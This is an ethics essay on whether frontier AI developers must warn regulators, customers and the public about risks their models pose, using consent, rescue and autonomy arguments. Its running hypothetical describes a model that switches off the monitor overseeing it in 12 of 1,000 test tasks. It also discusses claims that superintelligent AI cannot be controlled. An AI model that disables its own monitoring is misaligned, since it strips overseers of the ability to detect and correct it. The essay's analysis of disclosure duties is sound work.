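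When there are several possible rescuers, Miller thinks the duty falls on the group, which has to divide the work fairly. If five people are standing near five drowning victims and four of the bystanders walk away, justice requires the fifth to save one victim. Saving the others may be a humanitarian duty, but those victims cannot claim that the fifth person wronged them. Bauhn disagrees and argues that if others refuse to help, you have to do more than your fair share as long as you would sacrifice little by doing so.

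Suppose five developers have each found that their models switch off monitors, but none wants to publish first because it would lose customers to the other four. On Miller's view, the five must arrange to publish together, and if the others refuse, a developer that offered to take part has only a humanitarian duty to publish alone. On Bauhn's view, that developer must publish alone if it can bear the loss. But the developers differ somewhat from people standing around the same pond, because each has logs about its own model that the others cannot publish. Each is therefore the only possible rescuer from the danger recorded in its own logs. Fair shares matter more for work that any of them could do, such as funding research into why models switch off monitors.

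### Four people who know about a crack

Suppose a footbridge has a crack in its main beam and could fail under a crowd. Four people know this: a passer-by who noticed the crack, the inspector the town pays to check the bridge, the builder who put it up, and a rival builder who once had a similar crack in one of her own bridges. They have the same evidence and understand it equally well. All four should speak up if nobody else will, but their duties differ.

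The passer-by has what Bauhn calls a duty of necessity, which a person has because nobody else will act. She should ring the town and, in the meantime, stop a school party from crossing. Once someone competent has taken over, she can go home. The rival builder is in nearly the same position, though the town may take her warning more seriously because she understands bridges, or less seriously because she wants the contract to replace this one.

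The inspector, like a lifeguard, has a relational duty, Bauhn's term for a duty that comes from a special connection to the people in danger. Rulli and Millum trace such professional duties to the history of the profession, an implicit contract with society, and the person's choice to take the job. The inspector has to look for cracks, whereas the passer-by only has to report one she happens to see.

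The builder resembles the person in another of Bauhn's examples who pushed the child into the water and therefore has a special duty to pull the child out. Her duty does not end with one phone call. If the town does nothing, she should put up a barrier herself, and she is not excused from replacing the beam because of its price, although a passer-by would be.

The builder's larger duty may come from the duty not to harm. If the bridge falls, the passer-by who kept quiet will have failed to save people, but the builder will have harmed them with something she made. She can prevent that harm by warning them. On this view, her knowledge of the crack triggers the duty but is not its ground, like the arrival of Friday in Ana's promise to return Ben's book. We can test this by supposing that nobody ever checked the beam. The builder may well still be at fault when it breaks, but the passer-by is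 not.

One objection to this explanation is that the builder, unlike the person who pushed the child, may have no wrongdoing to correct. Suppose she did excellent work and a freak flood cracked the beam. She could still owe more than the passer-by because she chose to put people above a river and took money for it, so it seems fair that she should bear the burden of keeping them safe. But this reply relies on her choice and her profit as well as on her having caused the danger.

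A more serious objection is that control over a danger seems to be enough for a strong duty, whether or not one made it. If the builder sold the bridge years ago to a company that collects tolls, that company has to close the bridge as soon as it learns of the crack, even though it didn't build it. Frontier developers usually have both made the danger and kept control of it. An exception is a developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Warning the people exposed may be one of the few things the developer can still do for them.

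The duty not to harm does not always require a warning, either. If the builder found the crack the night before the bridge opened and replaced the beam by morning, there would be no danger to warn anyone about. Similarly, a developer that deleted its model after the 12 incidents, and made sure that none of its other models behaved the same way, could satisfy this duty without telling anyone. It might still have a reason to tell other developers, since they may train their models by similar methods, just as the rival builder may have bought beams from the same foundry. But this is a reason of rescue, because it concerns dangers that other people have made.

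In other cases a warning is not enough. If the bridge is the only way to the hospital, the builder cannot just put up a sign about the crack and let people cross at their own risk. Her first duty is to make the bridge safe or close it. Walters's storekeeper had the same problem with cigarettes, because warning people about a danger does not entitle someone to keep creating it.

### Choosing not to know

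If the duty to warn rested on knowledge, a company could avoid it by staying ignorant. The philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of rescue, which Bauhn quotes, applies "whenever some person knows" that others will suffer basic harms unless he acts. Suppose a second developer trains a similar model and never runs the 1,000 tasks. Its model may switch off monitors just as often, but the company knows of no incident, so by this principle it owes nobody a warning. The first developer owes one because it was careful enough to run the tasks.

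Miller's account leaves the same gap. People have no prior duty to go where they are likely to have to rescue someone. Someone who goes out of his way to avoid such places is "something of a moral louse", but he breaches no duty to the victims he might have saved. Miller allows that we may have to learn basic skills such as first aid. This seems about right for bystanders, because if everyone had to look for every danger to everyone else, the search would never end.

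People who create dangers have a duty to look for them, so not knowing about a danger does not always excuse them. A driver has to look behind him before he reverses because he is about to move the car. If he hits a child, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not look and so did not know she was there. A pedestrian who walked past without looking behind the car needs no excuse. A duty not to harm would protect very few people if they could escape it by not looking. The *Tarasoff* court took a similar view of therapists when it included dangers they should have found in their duty.

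The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that people are culpable for acting in ignorance only if they are culpable for being ignorant. A developer can be to blame for not looking for a behaviour that it never imagined. It only has to know that new models sometimes do things their developers failed to predict, and every frontier developer knows this. A company also has less excuse than an individual who uses its model, because it can assign staff to the search and pay for outside help.

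Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, says in *Ignorance* (2009) that how hard people look should be in proportion to what is at stake. The example case illustrates why such a standard is needed. If the true rate of the behaviour is 1.2%, a developer that ran 50 tasks instead of 1,000 would have a 55% chance of seeing no incident. It could then truthfully report that it had tested the model and found nothing. With 400 tasks, the chance of seeing no incident falls below 1%. The extra 350 tasks would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

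No amount of testing can rule out every hazard, so at some point the developer may stop testing. It will then know what it has not tested, and its warning should include that too. For example, a developer that tells a regulator it saw no incidents should add that it tested 50 tasks.

The economist Talbot Page went further in a 1986 article on toxic chemicals. A firm that makes a chemical of uncertain toxicity risks the health of its workers, customers and the public, so Page favoured strict liability, even for firms whose ignorance was reasonable. This would give firms an incentive to find out how toxic their chemicals are, but a weaker one where the harm would exceed what they could pay. The duty to investigate therefore has to apply before any harm occurs, and it cannot depend on what the company already knows.

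### The developer and the evaluator

As a potential rescuer, the developer in the example case should tell the people who can reduce the danger, namely the regulator, the evaluator and the bookkeeper. It has little reason, as a rescuer, to tell the farmer, who is among the people the warning is meant to protect but can do almost nothing with the information. What the developer should disclose also depends on what would help. The evaluator needs the transcripts, while the count of 12 and a description of the tests may be enough for the regulator to start asking questions.

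Now suppose the evaluator has read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer intends to release the model without telling the regulator. The evaluator did not make the model and has no duty to repair it. Miller describes a similar case, in which a man on a beach sees a bather thrashing about and alerts the lifeguard, who wants to finish his beer and sandwich first. The man should go in himself, but the lifeguard has failed in a duty of justice and owes him compensation for any costs. Similarly, the evaluator should press the developer to report the incidents and, if the developer refuses, consider reporting them itself.

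The evaluator's expertise and role give it a stronger duty to warn than the student with the laptop has, but its promise of confidentiality gives a warning greater downsides. Developers might stop showing it transcripts, and later hazards might then go unnoticed, harming the people it wants to protect. This is a reason to report confidentially to the regulator rather than publicly. The evaluator could reasonably wait for more tests if it thought the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1% and no release was planned for months, but not if it thought the chance was 2% and the release was on Monday. Once the regulator has the transcripts and is acting on them, the evaluator can stop, like the passer-by after her phone call.

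The developer has to do more, because it made the model and still controls it. It has to keep the model away from systems where it could do damage, find out why the model switched off the monitor, and not release it while the risk is unreasonable. It also has to run the same tests on the earlier model, which the bookkeeper uses, and warn her if it cannot rule out the same behaviour. The developer owes these duties to the farmer too, because exposing him to an unreasonable risk would wrong him even if he never heard of it. A duty to tell him about the risk is harder to derive from these duties, because telling him would hardly make him safer.

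## Respect for persons as a reason to warn

Telling the farmer about the 12 incidents would hardly make him safer, but he might still want to know. He may be deciding whether to take out a 25-year loan for a barn or whether to urge his daughter to take over the farm. He probably assumes that the next 25 years will be roughly like the last 25, and the developer has evidence that bears on that.

Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. For Kant, people have this standing because they can set goals for themselves and act on reasons. Many later philosophers speak of respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Hill uses this idea in *Autonomy and benevolent lies* (1991) to explain what is wrong with kindly meant lies. According to the summary of the argument in *A Time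 to Lie* (2011), respecting autonomy involves giving people a realistic picture of their situation, even a bleak one, and letting them decide what to do with it.

Most people agree that autonomy deserves respect, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* points out that the reason is not obvious. Many people think running your own life is part of living well. If that were the whole explanation, respecting people would be one more way of making them better off. The Kantian explanation is that people have authority over their own lives, whether or not they use it well.

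On the Kantian explanation, silence can wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a doctor learns from an old post-mortem report that Clara's late father had Huntington's disease, which is fatal and incurable, and which Clara has a 50% chance of having inherited. The doctor says nothing because he thinks she will be happier not knowing. Clara has two children and never falls ill, because she did not inherit the disease. When she finds the report years later, she can complain that the doctor decided for her whether she would know the odds before having children, even though his silence did not make her life worse.

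### A disaster nobody can prevent

Clara might have used the information to avoid passing on the disease, so concern for her and others' welfare could also explain why the doctor should have told her. A clearer test is a disaster that a warning cannot prevent. In The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, said that if an extinction-level impact were inevitable, "ignorance for the populace is bliss", and that there is no point in a warning if nobody can do anything about the impact. *Warnings* (Solomon, 1995), also published by RAND, gives a general rule that could support Sommer's view: warn people if the warning is likely to do more good than harm.

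Suppose astronomers discover that an asteroid will kill everyone in six months. Nobody caused this or can stop it, so neither the duty of rescue nor the duty not to harm gives the astronomers much reason to speak. But people would spend the six months differently if they knew. A woman might give up revising for an accountancy exam. Two estranged brothers might make up, and a man might repay money he stole from a friend. Families could gather, with enough food and medicine to make the end easier, and say goodbye.

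A follower of Solomon's rule can count the goodbyes and the reconciliation as benefits of the warning. To separate welfare from respect, we have to suppose that six months of dread would outweigh these benefits, and that the astronomers know this. Solomon's rule then favours silence. Anyone who still thinks it wrong to let the woman revise for an exam that will never take place must have a reason other than her welfare.

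That reason could be a broader idea of welfare, on which spending her last months on a pointless exam makes her life worse even if she never finds out. But the astronomers would still be judging what is best for her. On the Kantian view, this would wrong her even if they judged correctly, because it is up to her whether her last six months should be happy or well informed.

Some evidence suggests that people want to know about a death they cannot avoid. In *Information from physicians and retention of information by patients*, a study of people near the end of life, all twelve patients wanted to be well informed throughout their disease, which agrees with many other studies. The sample is small, and each patient was facing their own death, not everyone's. The study also puts less weight on information than a Kantian might, since it treats information as valuable only if patients want it or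 it serves their goals. On that view, if the twelve had wanted to know less, it would have been right to tell them less.

### Faden and Beauchamp on dangerous work

Dangerous jobs provide a less extreme case. In *The Right To Know In The Workplace* (1982), Faden and Beauchamp describe a growing consensus that employees have a right to know about health hazards at work, and that there is a matching moral obligation to tell them. In 1977 several US agencies, including the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, told the Senate that workers had a right to know whether they were exposed to hazardous chemicals and physical agents that the government regulated. In 1980 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces the safety rules, guaranteed workers access to medical and exposure records.

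Faden and Beauchamp weigh two grounds for telling workers about risks, autonomy and beneficence (the duty to promote other people's welfare). Autonomy supports disclosure because workers have to decide whether the wage is worth the risk, or whether to try for a baby while working with lead. An employer who hides the risk takes these decisions away from them for the sake of production, which comes close to using them merely as a means. NIOSH's *Ethical Principles* lists "complete and full disclosure of work-related harm" as an example of respect for autonomy.

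Beneficence usually supports disclosure too, since a worker who knows that a solvent damages the liver can wear a mask and see a doctor. But sometimes the information itself would do harm. Faden and Beauchamp accept that beneficence can then conflict with autonomy, and that we may withhold the information in some circumstances. Millar reports this in *The Right to Know in the Workplace* and uses it to argue against an absolute right to know.

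Millar had faced the question in practice as director of NIOSH. In 1981 the institute had to decide whether to notify individual workers when studies of causes of death that used their records found that their group was at risk. It normally published such findings in scientific journals, which few of the workers would read. Its lawyers advised that it had no legal duty to notify each worker and might incur liability if it did, but an ethics committee advised that it had a moral duty to inform them. A letter could help a worker get a diagnosis or claim compensation, though it could not undo the exposure. Peter Barth, an economist who responded to Millar's talk, said that rights to compensation were "very hollow" for people who never learned what they had worked with.

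Millar concludes that anyone who withholds information about a workplace hazard has to prove a compelling reason for doing so. The reason would probably have to be that telling workers was likely to cost more lives than not telling them, which Millar thinks very unlikely in practice. An employer who only fears bad publicity or anxious staff would struggle to meet this standard. But if respect is a separate reason to warn, the standard gives the wrong result in the asteroid case. The warning would save nobody, so if it drove a few people to suicide, Millar's standard would allow the astronomers to keep everyone else in ignorance for six months.

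Respect for autonomy is a reason to warn workers even when they cannot refuse the hazard. A miner in a town with one mine may learn that the dust is dangerous and still have to work there. Gibson (1984), in *The Case of the Burnside Foundry*, argues that workers cannot give informed consent to a hazard without an effective right to refuse it. The mine's owner therefore cannot say that the miner accepted the risk just because he knew about it. But the owner still has to tell him, because the miner can then ask for better ventilation, get his lungs checked and advise his son to learn another trade.

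Faden and Beauchamp also hold that the right to know needs other rights to support it. They identify six in US law:

- complaining to OSHA about a hazard
- accompanying its inspectors around the plant
- contesting how long an employer gets to fix a problem
- taking part in the legal proceedings
- asking NIOSH to evaluate a hazard
- receiving training and education that OSHA funds

The farmer is in a similar position to the miner but has even less power. He cannot escape the risk by quitting a job, accompany an inspector around the developer's offices or ask a public institute to test the model, so respecting him requires more than telling him about the risk.

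### Panic and despair

A developer might fear that news of a catastrophic risk would cause panic. Doctors have a similar worry about individual patients. *The Need to Know* describes therapeutic privilege, which allows a doctor to withhold information a patient would normally receive, to prevent serious harm to that patient. Smith, writing for the American Medical Association, reports that many people now consider the practice unethical because it can undermine trust.

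The AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) treats the problem as a conflict between the patient's welfare and their autonomy. A doctor who withholds information must monitor the patient, offer full disclosure once the patient can decide whether to receive it, and have a definite plan so that the delay does not become permanent. This fits the Kantian view fairly well, because a patient in shock may be temporarily unable to decide anything, and waiting a day can protect their ability to choose. In the asteroid case, a plan to tell everyone in seven months would not meet the AMA's requirements.

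The comparison with doctors gives developers only a weak excuse for withholding a warning. A doctor can examine one patient and judge how she will take the news, but a developer would have to make that judgement about millions of strangers. Most of them would still be able to make decisions after reading that a model had disabled the system monitoring it. A developer may also keep customers by staying silent, whereas a doctor rarely gains from a patient's ignorance.

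It is hard to say how likely panic is. SpaceNews reports predictions of denial, buck-passing and "panicky, ineffective decision-making" from a meeting of social scientists on asteroid warnings. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how people behaved after a real warning. If panic could kill people, for instance in a rush to leave a city, the astronomers would have a reason to take a few days to prepare the emergency services before the announcement, but not to cancel it.

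### People who would rather not know

Some people do not want bad news, and many writers on medicine defend a right not to know, for example about one's own genes. *The right not to know* (2004) bases this right on autonomy. *The Right to Know*, an article about unexpected findings in medical research, explains that when people receive information they did not want, somebody else has made the choice between knowledge and ignorance for them.

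Respect for autonomy can be a reason to leave people without knowledge if they have chosen not to have it. Critics find this incoherent because people need knowledge to run their own lives, an objection Bortolotti (2012) examines in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*. But someone who knows that he has a 50% chance of Huntington's disease can decline the test because he wants to live without the answer. He is running his own life, and he knows what kind of information he is turning down. Clara had no such choice, because the doctor never told her that there was anything to ask about.

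Dive (2021) argues in *From a Right to a Preference* that a wish not to know is only a preference, which doctors should weigh with other considerations, and that it lacks the status of the right to know. The difference matters when a warning concerns everyone. One brother may want to spend his last six months in ignorance, but the astronomers cannot keep the other brother ignorant to grant that wish. They can publish the news and let people avoid the details, although the main point would be very hard to avoid if the news were about an asteroid.

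The farmer could much more easily ignore a report about an AI model. He is free to do so, but the regulator is not. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients may have an obligation to know if their ignorance would burden other people. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the regulator, whose job is to protect the public, and to some extent to the bookkeeper, who is responsible for her clients' accounts.

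### Vague warnings and honest silence

If respect requires warnings because people need them to make decisions, it seems to require none when the danger is too vague to affect any decision. For example, a warning that something terrible might happen one day gives nobody a reason to cancel an exam. Too many vague warnings may even make people less attentive, since, as Solomon observes, people can become used to warnings.

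However, a warning can be vague because nobody knows more or because the company has left something out. The developer does not know whether its models will cause a catastrophe, so giving its staff's range of estimates would be honest. But it does know about the 12 incidents, and if it says only that "advanced AI may pose risks", it is withholding information that could help someone decide. Readers might not understand the fuller statement, but that is a separate problem.

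A harder objection is that respect may forbid deception without requiring disclosure. Hill's argument is about lies, and the encyclopedia article *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* reports that discussion in medicine came to separate the obligation to disclose from the obligation not to lie. Kantians often hold, similarly, that we must never deceive anyone but have some freedom to choose whom to help and when. The nutritionist in the supermarket queue does not disrespect the man with the salty meals by keeping quiet about them.

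This objection is right about the nutritionist, but it helps the developer less. A company that publishes its good test results and leaves out the 12 incidents misleads its readers, even if every sentence it publishes is true. Also, the nutritionist has done nothing to the man in the queue, whereas the developer has exposed the farmer to a risk for its own purposes, or is about to, and its silence keeps him from responding.

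The astronomers are somewhere in between. They did not create the danger, but if the public pays them to watch the sky, people will take their silence to mean that they have seen nothing. An amateur who spotted the asteroid from her garden would neither have created the danger nor be relied on to report it. Many of us would still think she should tell someone, because hardly any fact could matter more to the plans of the people in danger, but her duty based on respect is less certain than the developer's.

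### What the developer owes the farmer

In the example case, respect requires the developer to tell the bookkeeper about the 12 incidents and say whether the model she uses behaves the same way. She can then decide for herself whether the time she saves is worth the risk. The developer may advise her to keep using the model, but may not hide the result because it thinks she would overreact.

How much the news matters to the farmer depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it would kill a million people, his own chance of dying is tiny and unlikely to change his plans. If it would kill everyone, his chance of dying is the staff's full estimate of 0.1% to 2%. US farm work kills roughly 20 in every 100,000 workers a year, so this is comparable to the risk from 5 to 100 years of farm work. Some people would ignore a risk of that size, while others would reconsider a 25-year loan or spend more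 time with their children. The developer does not know how the farmer would respond, and respecting him means leaving that choice to him.

The developer could publish a short statement in plain language rather than write to everyone individually. In it, the developer could give the count of 12 in 1,000, explain that the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, give the range of its staff's estimates and describe what it is doing about the problem. The farmer does not need the transcripts. As with the duty not to harm, the developer has much less reason to tell him if it has removed the danger, because the incidents no longer affect his plans.

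The developer owes the farmer the information because the developer is putting his life at risk and he has to decide how to live it. This is true whether or not he has bought anything or could make the world safer. Telling him is not the same as getting his permission. But if the developer releases the model without telling him and, by luck, no harm follows, he will still have the same complaint as Clara.

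## Informed consent to a risk that everyone bears

A surgeon who has explained the risks of an operation still has to wait for the patient to say yes. Informed consent is permission from someone who has the information they need to decide. The requirement gained prominence in medical research in reaction to abuses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The same idea supports an argument for disclosure by frontier developers:

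1. A company may expose people to a serious risk only if they validly consent.
2. Their consent is valid only if it is informed.
3. Only the developer has some of the information they need.

The developer may therefore expose people to the risk only if it discloses that information and they agree to be exposed. It can also comply by not exposing anyone.

The claim that serious risks require consent has support outside medicine. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) considers plans to deliberately alter the climate, which would affect people in every country. Wong reports a common view that imposing a significant risk on someone without their consent is wrong unless something else justifies it. Consent can also make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A patient's agreement, for example, is much of what makes it permissible for a surgeon to cut them.

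### Why consent depends on disclosure

Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), reject the obvious explanation of the duty to disclose, which is that people cannot consent to what they don't understand, so somebody has to explain it to them. They cite a study of US patients in cancer trials in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent required people to understand everything that researchers must tell them, most of these patients would not have given it.

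Millum and Bromwich compare two drug trials. In the first, the researcher tells a participant about every risk she knows of and adds that there may be unknown ones. The drug has a further risk that nobody has discovered. In the second, the researcher says the same thing, but she knows about the further risk and leaves it out. The participant's consent seems valid in the first trial and invalid in the second. He understands the same facts in both, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich argue that a researcher who withholds a relevant fact takes control of the participant's decision, as she would if she threatened him. This is true even if she only wants to spare him worry, as Clara's doctor did.

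On this account, someone who asks for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the other person's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it.

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) begins with a case that does not involve consent. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian taking a short cut through the site gets hurt. Whether the officials can say that this was the pedestrian's own choice depends on what they did beforehand, such as whether they publicised the danger. They had a duty to put the pedestrian in a good enough position to choose. Dougherty thinks anyone who asks for consent has a similar duty. If a surgeon does not tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the man would have refused had he known, the surgeon cannot appeal to the signed form. If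 the missing fact would have made no difference to his decision, the consent stands, though he can still complain of negligence.

On both accounts, a developer acts wrongly if it hides the 12 incidents from a customer who would have refused the model because of them. The accounts differ on a developer that never looked for incidents. For Millum and Bromwich, a researcher who carelessly fails to learn of a well-known risk breaches a professional duty, but the participant's consent is still valid. She does not control his decision, because she knows no more about the risk than he does. For Dougherty, the duty to disclose covers whatever the person asking for consent could reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 did not have to warn of dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who did so in 2000 would have had to warn of them.

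The developer that ran only 50 tasks truthfully reported no incidents. Its customers' consent is valid on Millum and Bromwich's account, but probably not on Dougherty's if the missing result would have changed their minds. Dougherty's account is better here, because a careless company has served its customers badly even if it never tried to control them.

Millum and Bromwich's condition about what people expect to hear also works less well outside medicine. Patients expect doctors to mention serious risks. If AI companies routinely kept bad results private, their customers might stop expecting to hear about them, and the companies' secrecy would then reduce their duty to disclose. Dougherty's account avoids this problem because it bases the duty on what would help the customer decide.

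### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has started to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no.

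Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. The cases differ in three main ways. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. The stakes are about eight billion lives instead of four. The driver asks the people whose lives he might risk, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's obligation to show restraint.

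This is doubtful for the size of the stakes, because the benefits grow too. Saving four people five minutes each is a small benefit, and a very useful model might save billions of people much more time. But the driver's question matters however large the benefit is. Suppose that instead of asking, he says "there's a 1% chance this will kill us" and accelerates. His passengers now know everything he knows, but he has still wronged them. Even if they had all said "yes", the crew of the ship would not have agreed to have a car land on them.

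Häggström finds one striking precedent for risking everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but three of them studied the question more closely, and their report still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. The harmless outcome does not excuse them by the standard of consent, because nobody outside the project had agreed to the risk they believed they were taking.

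### A veto for everyone

If everyone affected must consent, anyone can stop a project by refusing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised this problem in 2006 for attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to fields such as engineering. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is planning a bypass, and each resident independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is about 1 in 23,000. If only one person in a million refused to accept a new AI model, 8,000 people worldwide would refuse. Häggström points out that if everyone had such a veto, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop.

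If a company instead asked everyone and went ahead despite some refusals, Hansson would not call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Unlike a patient, who can avoid an operation by refusing it, the farmer bears the risk from AI whatever he answers.

One way to limit the problem is to require unanimous consent only for projects with extreme risks, such as at least a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. People could not then veto bypasses, dams or vaccines, and technology in general would not stop, because very few projects carry that much risk. Some people want a similar requirement for AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, without humanity's explicit consent.

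But a veto can also expose people to risks they have not accepted. Suppose one of the taxi's passengers is bleeding heavily and the hospital is on the other side of the canal. If the others refuse to jump, she may die from a delay she never agreed to. Someone with an incurable disease could object for the same reason to a veto on AI that might find a cure. The driver should not simply overrule the other passengers, but their refusal is less decisive than it was when jumping would save only five minutes.

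Hansson also objects that, even if people can refuse, asking for consent directs attention to whether the public accepts a finished proposal, when people should also be able to help develop the alternatives. The farmer might prefer that the developer train the model differently or release it only to hospitals, but he can't say so by answering yes or no.

A developer that cannot get everyone's consent might reply that it may do what is best for them instead. One of Dougherty's cases seems to support this. A medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis, and waiting for engineers carries a 10% risk that the shelter collapses and kills the refugee. They share no language, so the medic can only gesture, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty does not think this is valid consent to the move, because the refugee knows neither the risk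 of paralysis nor the alternatives. The medic has to do whatever is in the refugee's best interests.

The developer's position is different from the medic's. The refugee was already in danger, and every option the medic had was risky or harmful. The developer would be creating a danger, can usually wait, and can explain the risk to the farmer in a language he speaks. Dougherty also thinks that refusing takes less understanding than consenting, so a thumbs-down could have counted against moving the refugee even though the thumbs-up did not justify the move.

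### Consenting to something nobody can predict

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, more radically, that nobody can give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict. If he is right, even complete disclosure cannot make consent to such a system valid.

Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He reasons that anyone who could predict them could also make them, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. He also thinks that advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it did give. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he recalled taking almost a decade to realise that people were not going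 to control such machines.

The proof rules out predicting every decision, but people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Yampolskiy accepts this limit in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), saying that unpredictability still allows statistical predictions that are better than random.

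Valid consent does not usually require a step-by-step prediction. A patient can agree to a drug even if nobody knows exactly how it works. Dougherty thinks someone who knows roughly how likely and how bad an operation's side effects are can accept them without grasping what they would be like. Otherwise, hardly anyone could consent to complicated surgery.

For catastrophic risks from AI, though, it is hard to know even roughly how likely the harm is. The staff's estimates in the example case run from 0.1% to 2%, and they could all be wrong. Yampolskiy says that a superintelligence is especially unpredictable in novel domains, where past statistics would help least. Dougherty's account suggests that people do not know enough to accept a risk if nobody can say whether it is tiny or enormous. Millum and Bromwich require less understanding. On their view, a volunteer can validly consent to a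 danger of unknown size if she knows what she is agreeing to and the company has told her everything relevant, including that nobody knows the odds.

Yampolskiy's objection therefore goes too far for a model like the one the bookkeeper uses, which is far from a superintelligence, but it is more convincing for systems beyond human understanding. Where it succeeds, it is a reason not to expose people to the system at all. It does not excuse a developer from disclosing what it knows, because people would need that information to see that they cannot give informed consent.

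### Users, hypothetical consent and votes

The main problem with asking only a developer's users for consent is that they cannot accept a risk for non-users. Users can refuse a product, and Hansson accepts that informed consent may apply to a company's relations with individual customers. But someone who uses a chatbot to translate letters has agreed to a translation service, not to a project to build machines more capable than people. Some people also use AI only because their competitors do, and would prefer that nobody had it.

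The developer could instead look for implied consent in the risks that people already take. The farmer accepts some risk of dying at work, so perhaps he would accept a similar risk from AI. Wong doubts such comparisons because people may apply different values in different parts of their lives, and the probabilities for a new technology may be unknown. The method also lets experts infer other people's consent without asking them. And unlike the risk from AI, the farmer's risk comes from work that he chose, earns his living from and could stop.

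Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give under certain conditions, such as being fully informed and rational. It is the easiest kind to obtain, since the developer does not have to ask anyone. But as Wong explains, it is unclear why an agreement that nobody has made should justify anything. If the imagined conditions matter because they make a decision fair, that fairness justifies it, and the consent adds no further justification.

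Informed people also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development over a chance of human extinction below 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström estimates the current risk at double-digit percentages and would accept only a far smaller one. Häggström also warns against applying a 2% limit to each new model separately. If each of 35 releases carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after the last one. Someone who would accept the risk from one model might well refuse the combined risk from 35.

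The developer cannot settle such disagreements by pointing to its expertise. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing more than others does not by itself give someone authority over them. A developer may be right that the farmer would accept the risk if he understood it, but that alone does not entitle it to accept the risk for him.

Relying on hypothetical consent would also weaken the argument for disclosure, because the developer could conclude that the farmer would agree if he knew about the risk, and never tell him.

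People who are not yet born cannot be asked for their consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that future generations would inherit. If the same is true of AI, any objection on behalf of the farmer's future grandchildren needs another basis, such as the duty not to harm them.

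Häggström favours collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This would also require disclosure, because voters cannot consider evidence that a developer keeps private. But if the farmer votes against a model and loses, he has not consented to it as a patient consents to surgery. The result may still bind him, but through the authority of democratic decisions rather than his own permission.

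### What consent permits in the example case

Suppose the developer offers its new model to the bookkeeper. If the developer hides the 12 incidents and she would have refused because of them, it cannot defend itself by saying she clicked "accept". If it clearly describes the incidents in a notice that she chooses not to read, her consent can still be valid. Dougherty holds people responsible for their ignorance when they skip terms of a reasonable length, but not when the important facts are on page 60.

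If she reads the notice and accepts, she consents to the risk to her own work. She does not consent on behalf of her clients, who may want to know what has access to their accounts. Nor does she consent to the risk of a catastrophe, because she would bear that risk even if she declined the product, just as the farmer does.

Disclosure is necessary for consent but cannot replace it. Suppose the developer publishes the plain statement that respect for the farmer requires, and he writes back that he does not accept the risk. If consent is necessary, the developer may not then expose him to a serious risk, even though it has been completely open with him. If he reads the statement and does nothing, his silence is not consent, since he had no way to opt out.

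If the developer made the risk as small as the everyday risks that people impose on each other without asking, it would no longer need the farmer's consent. On this argument, it would not have to tell him anything either. If it cannot reduce the risk that far, the argument implies that it should not release the model unless something other than individual consent can justify the release. If Dougherty is right that refusing takes less understanding than consenting, the farmer's ignorance about AI does not entitle the developer to disregard his objection.

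## Developers as trustees of what they know

A trustee often acts for someone who cannot consent. Suppose a woman leaves her savings in trust for her six-year-old nephew and names a solicitor as trustee. The solicitor must make decisions for the boy's benefit without his agreement and, when he is old enough to ask, show him what happened to the money. If frontier developers have a similar relationship with the public, they owe information even to people who have not agreed to the risk developers impose on them.

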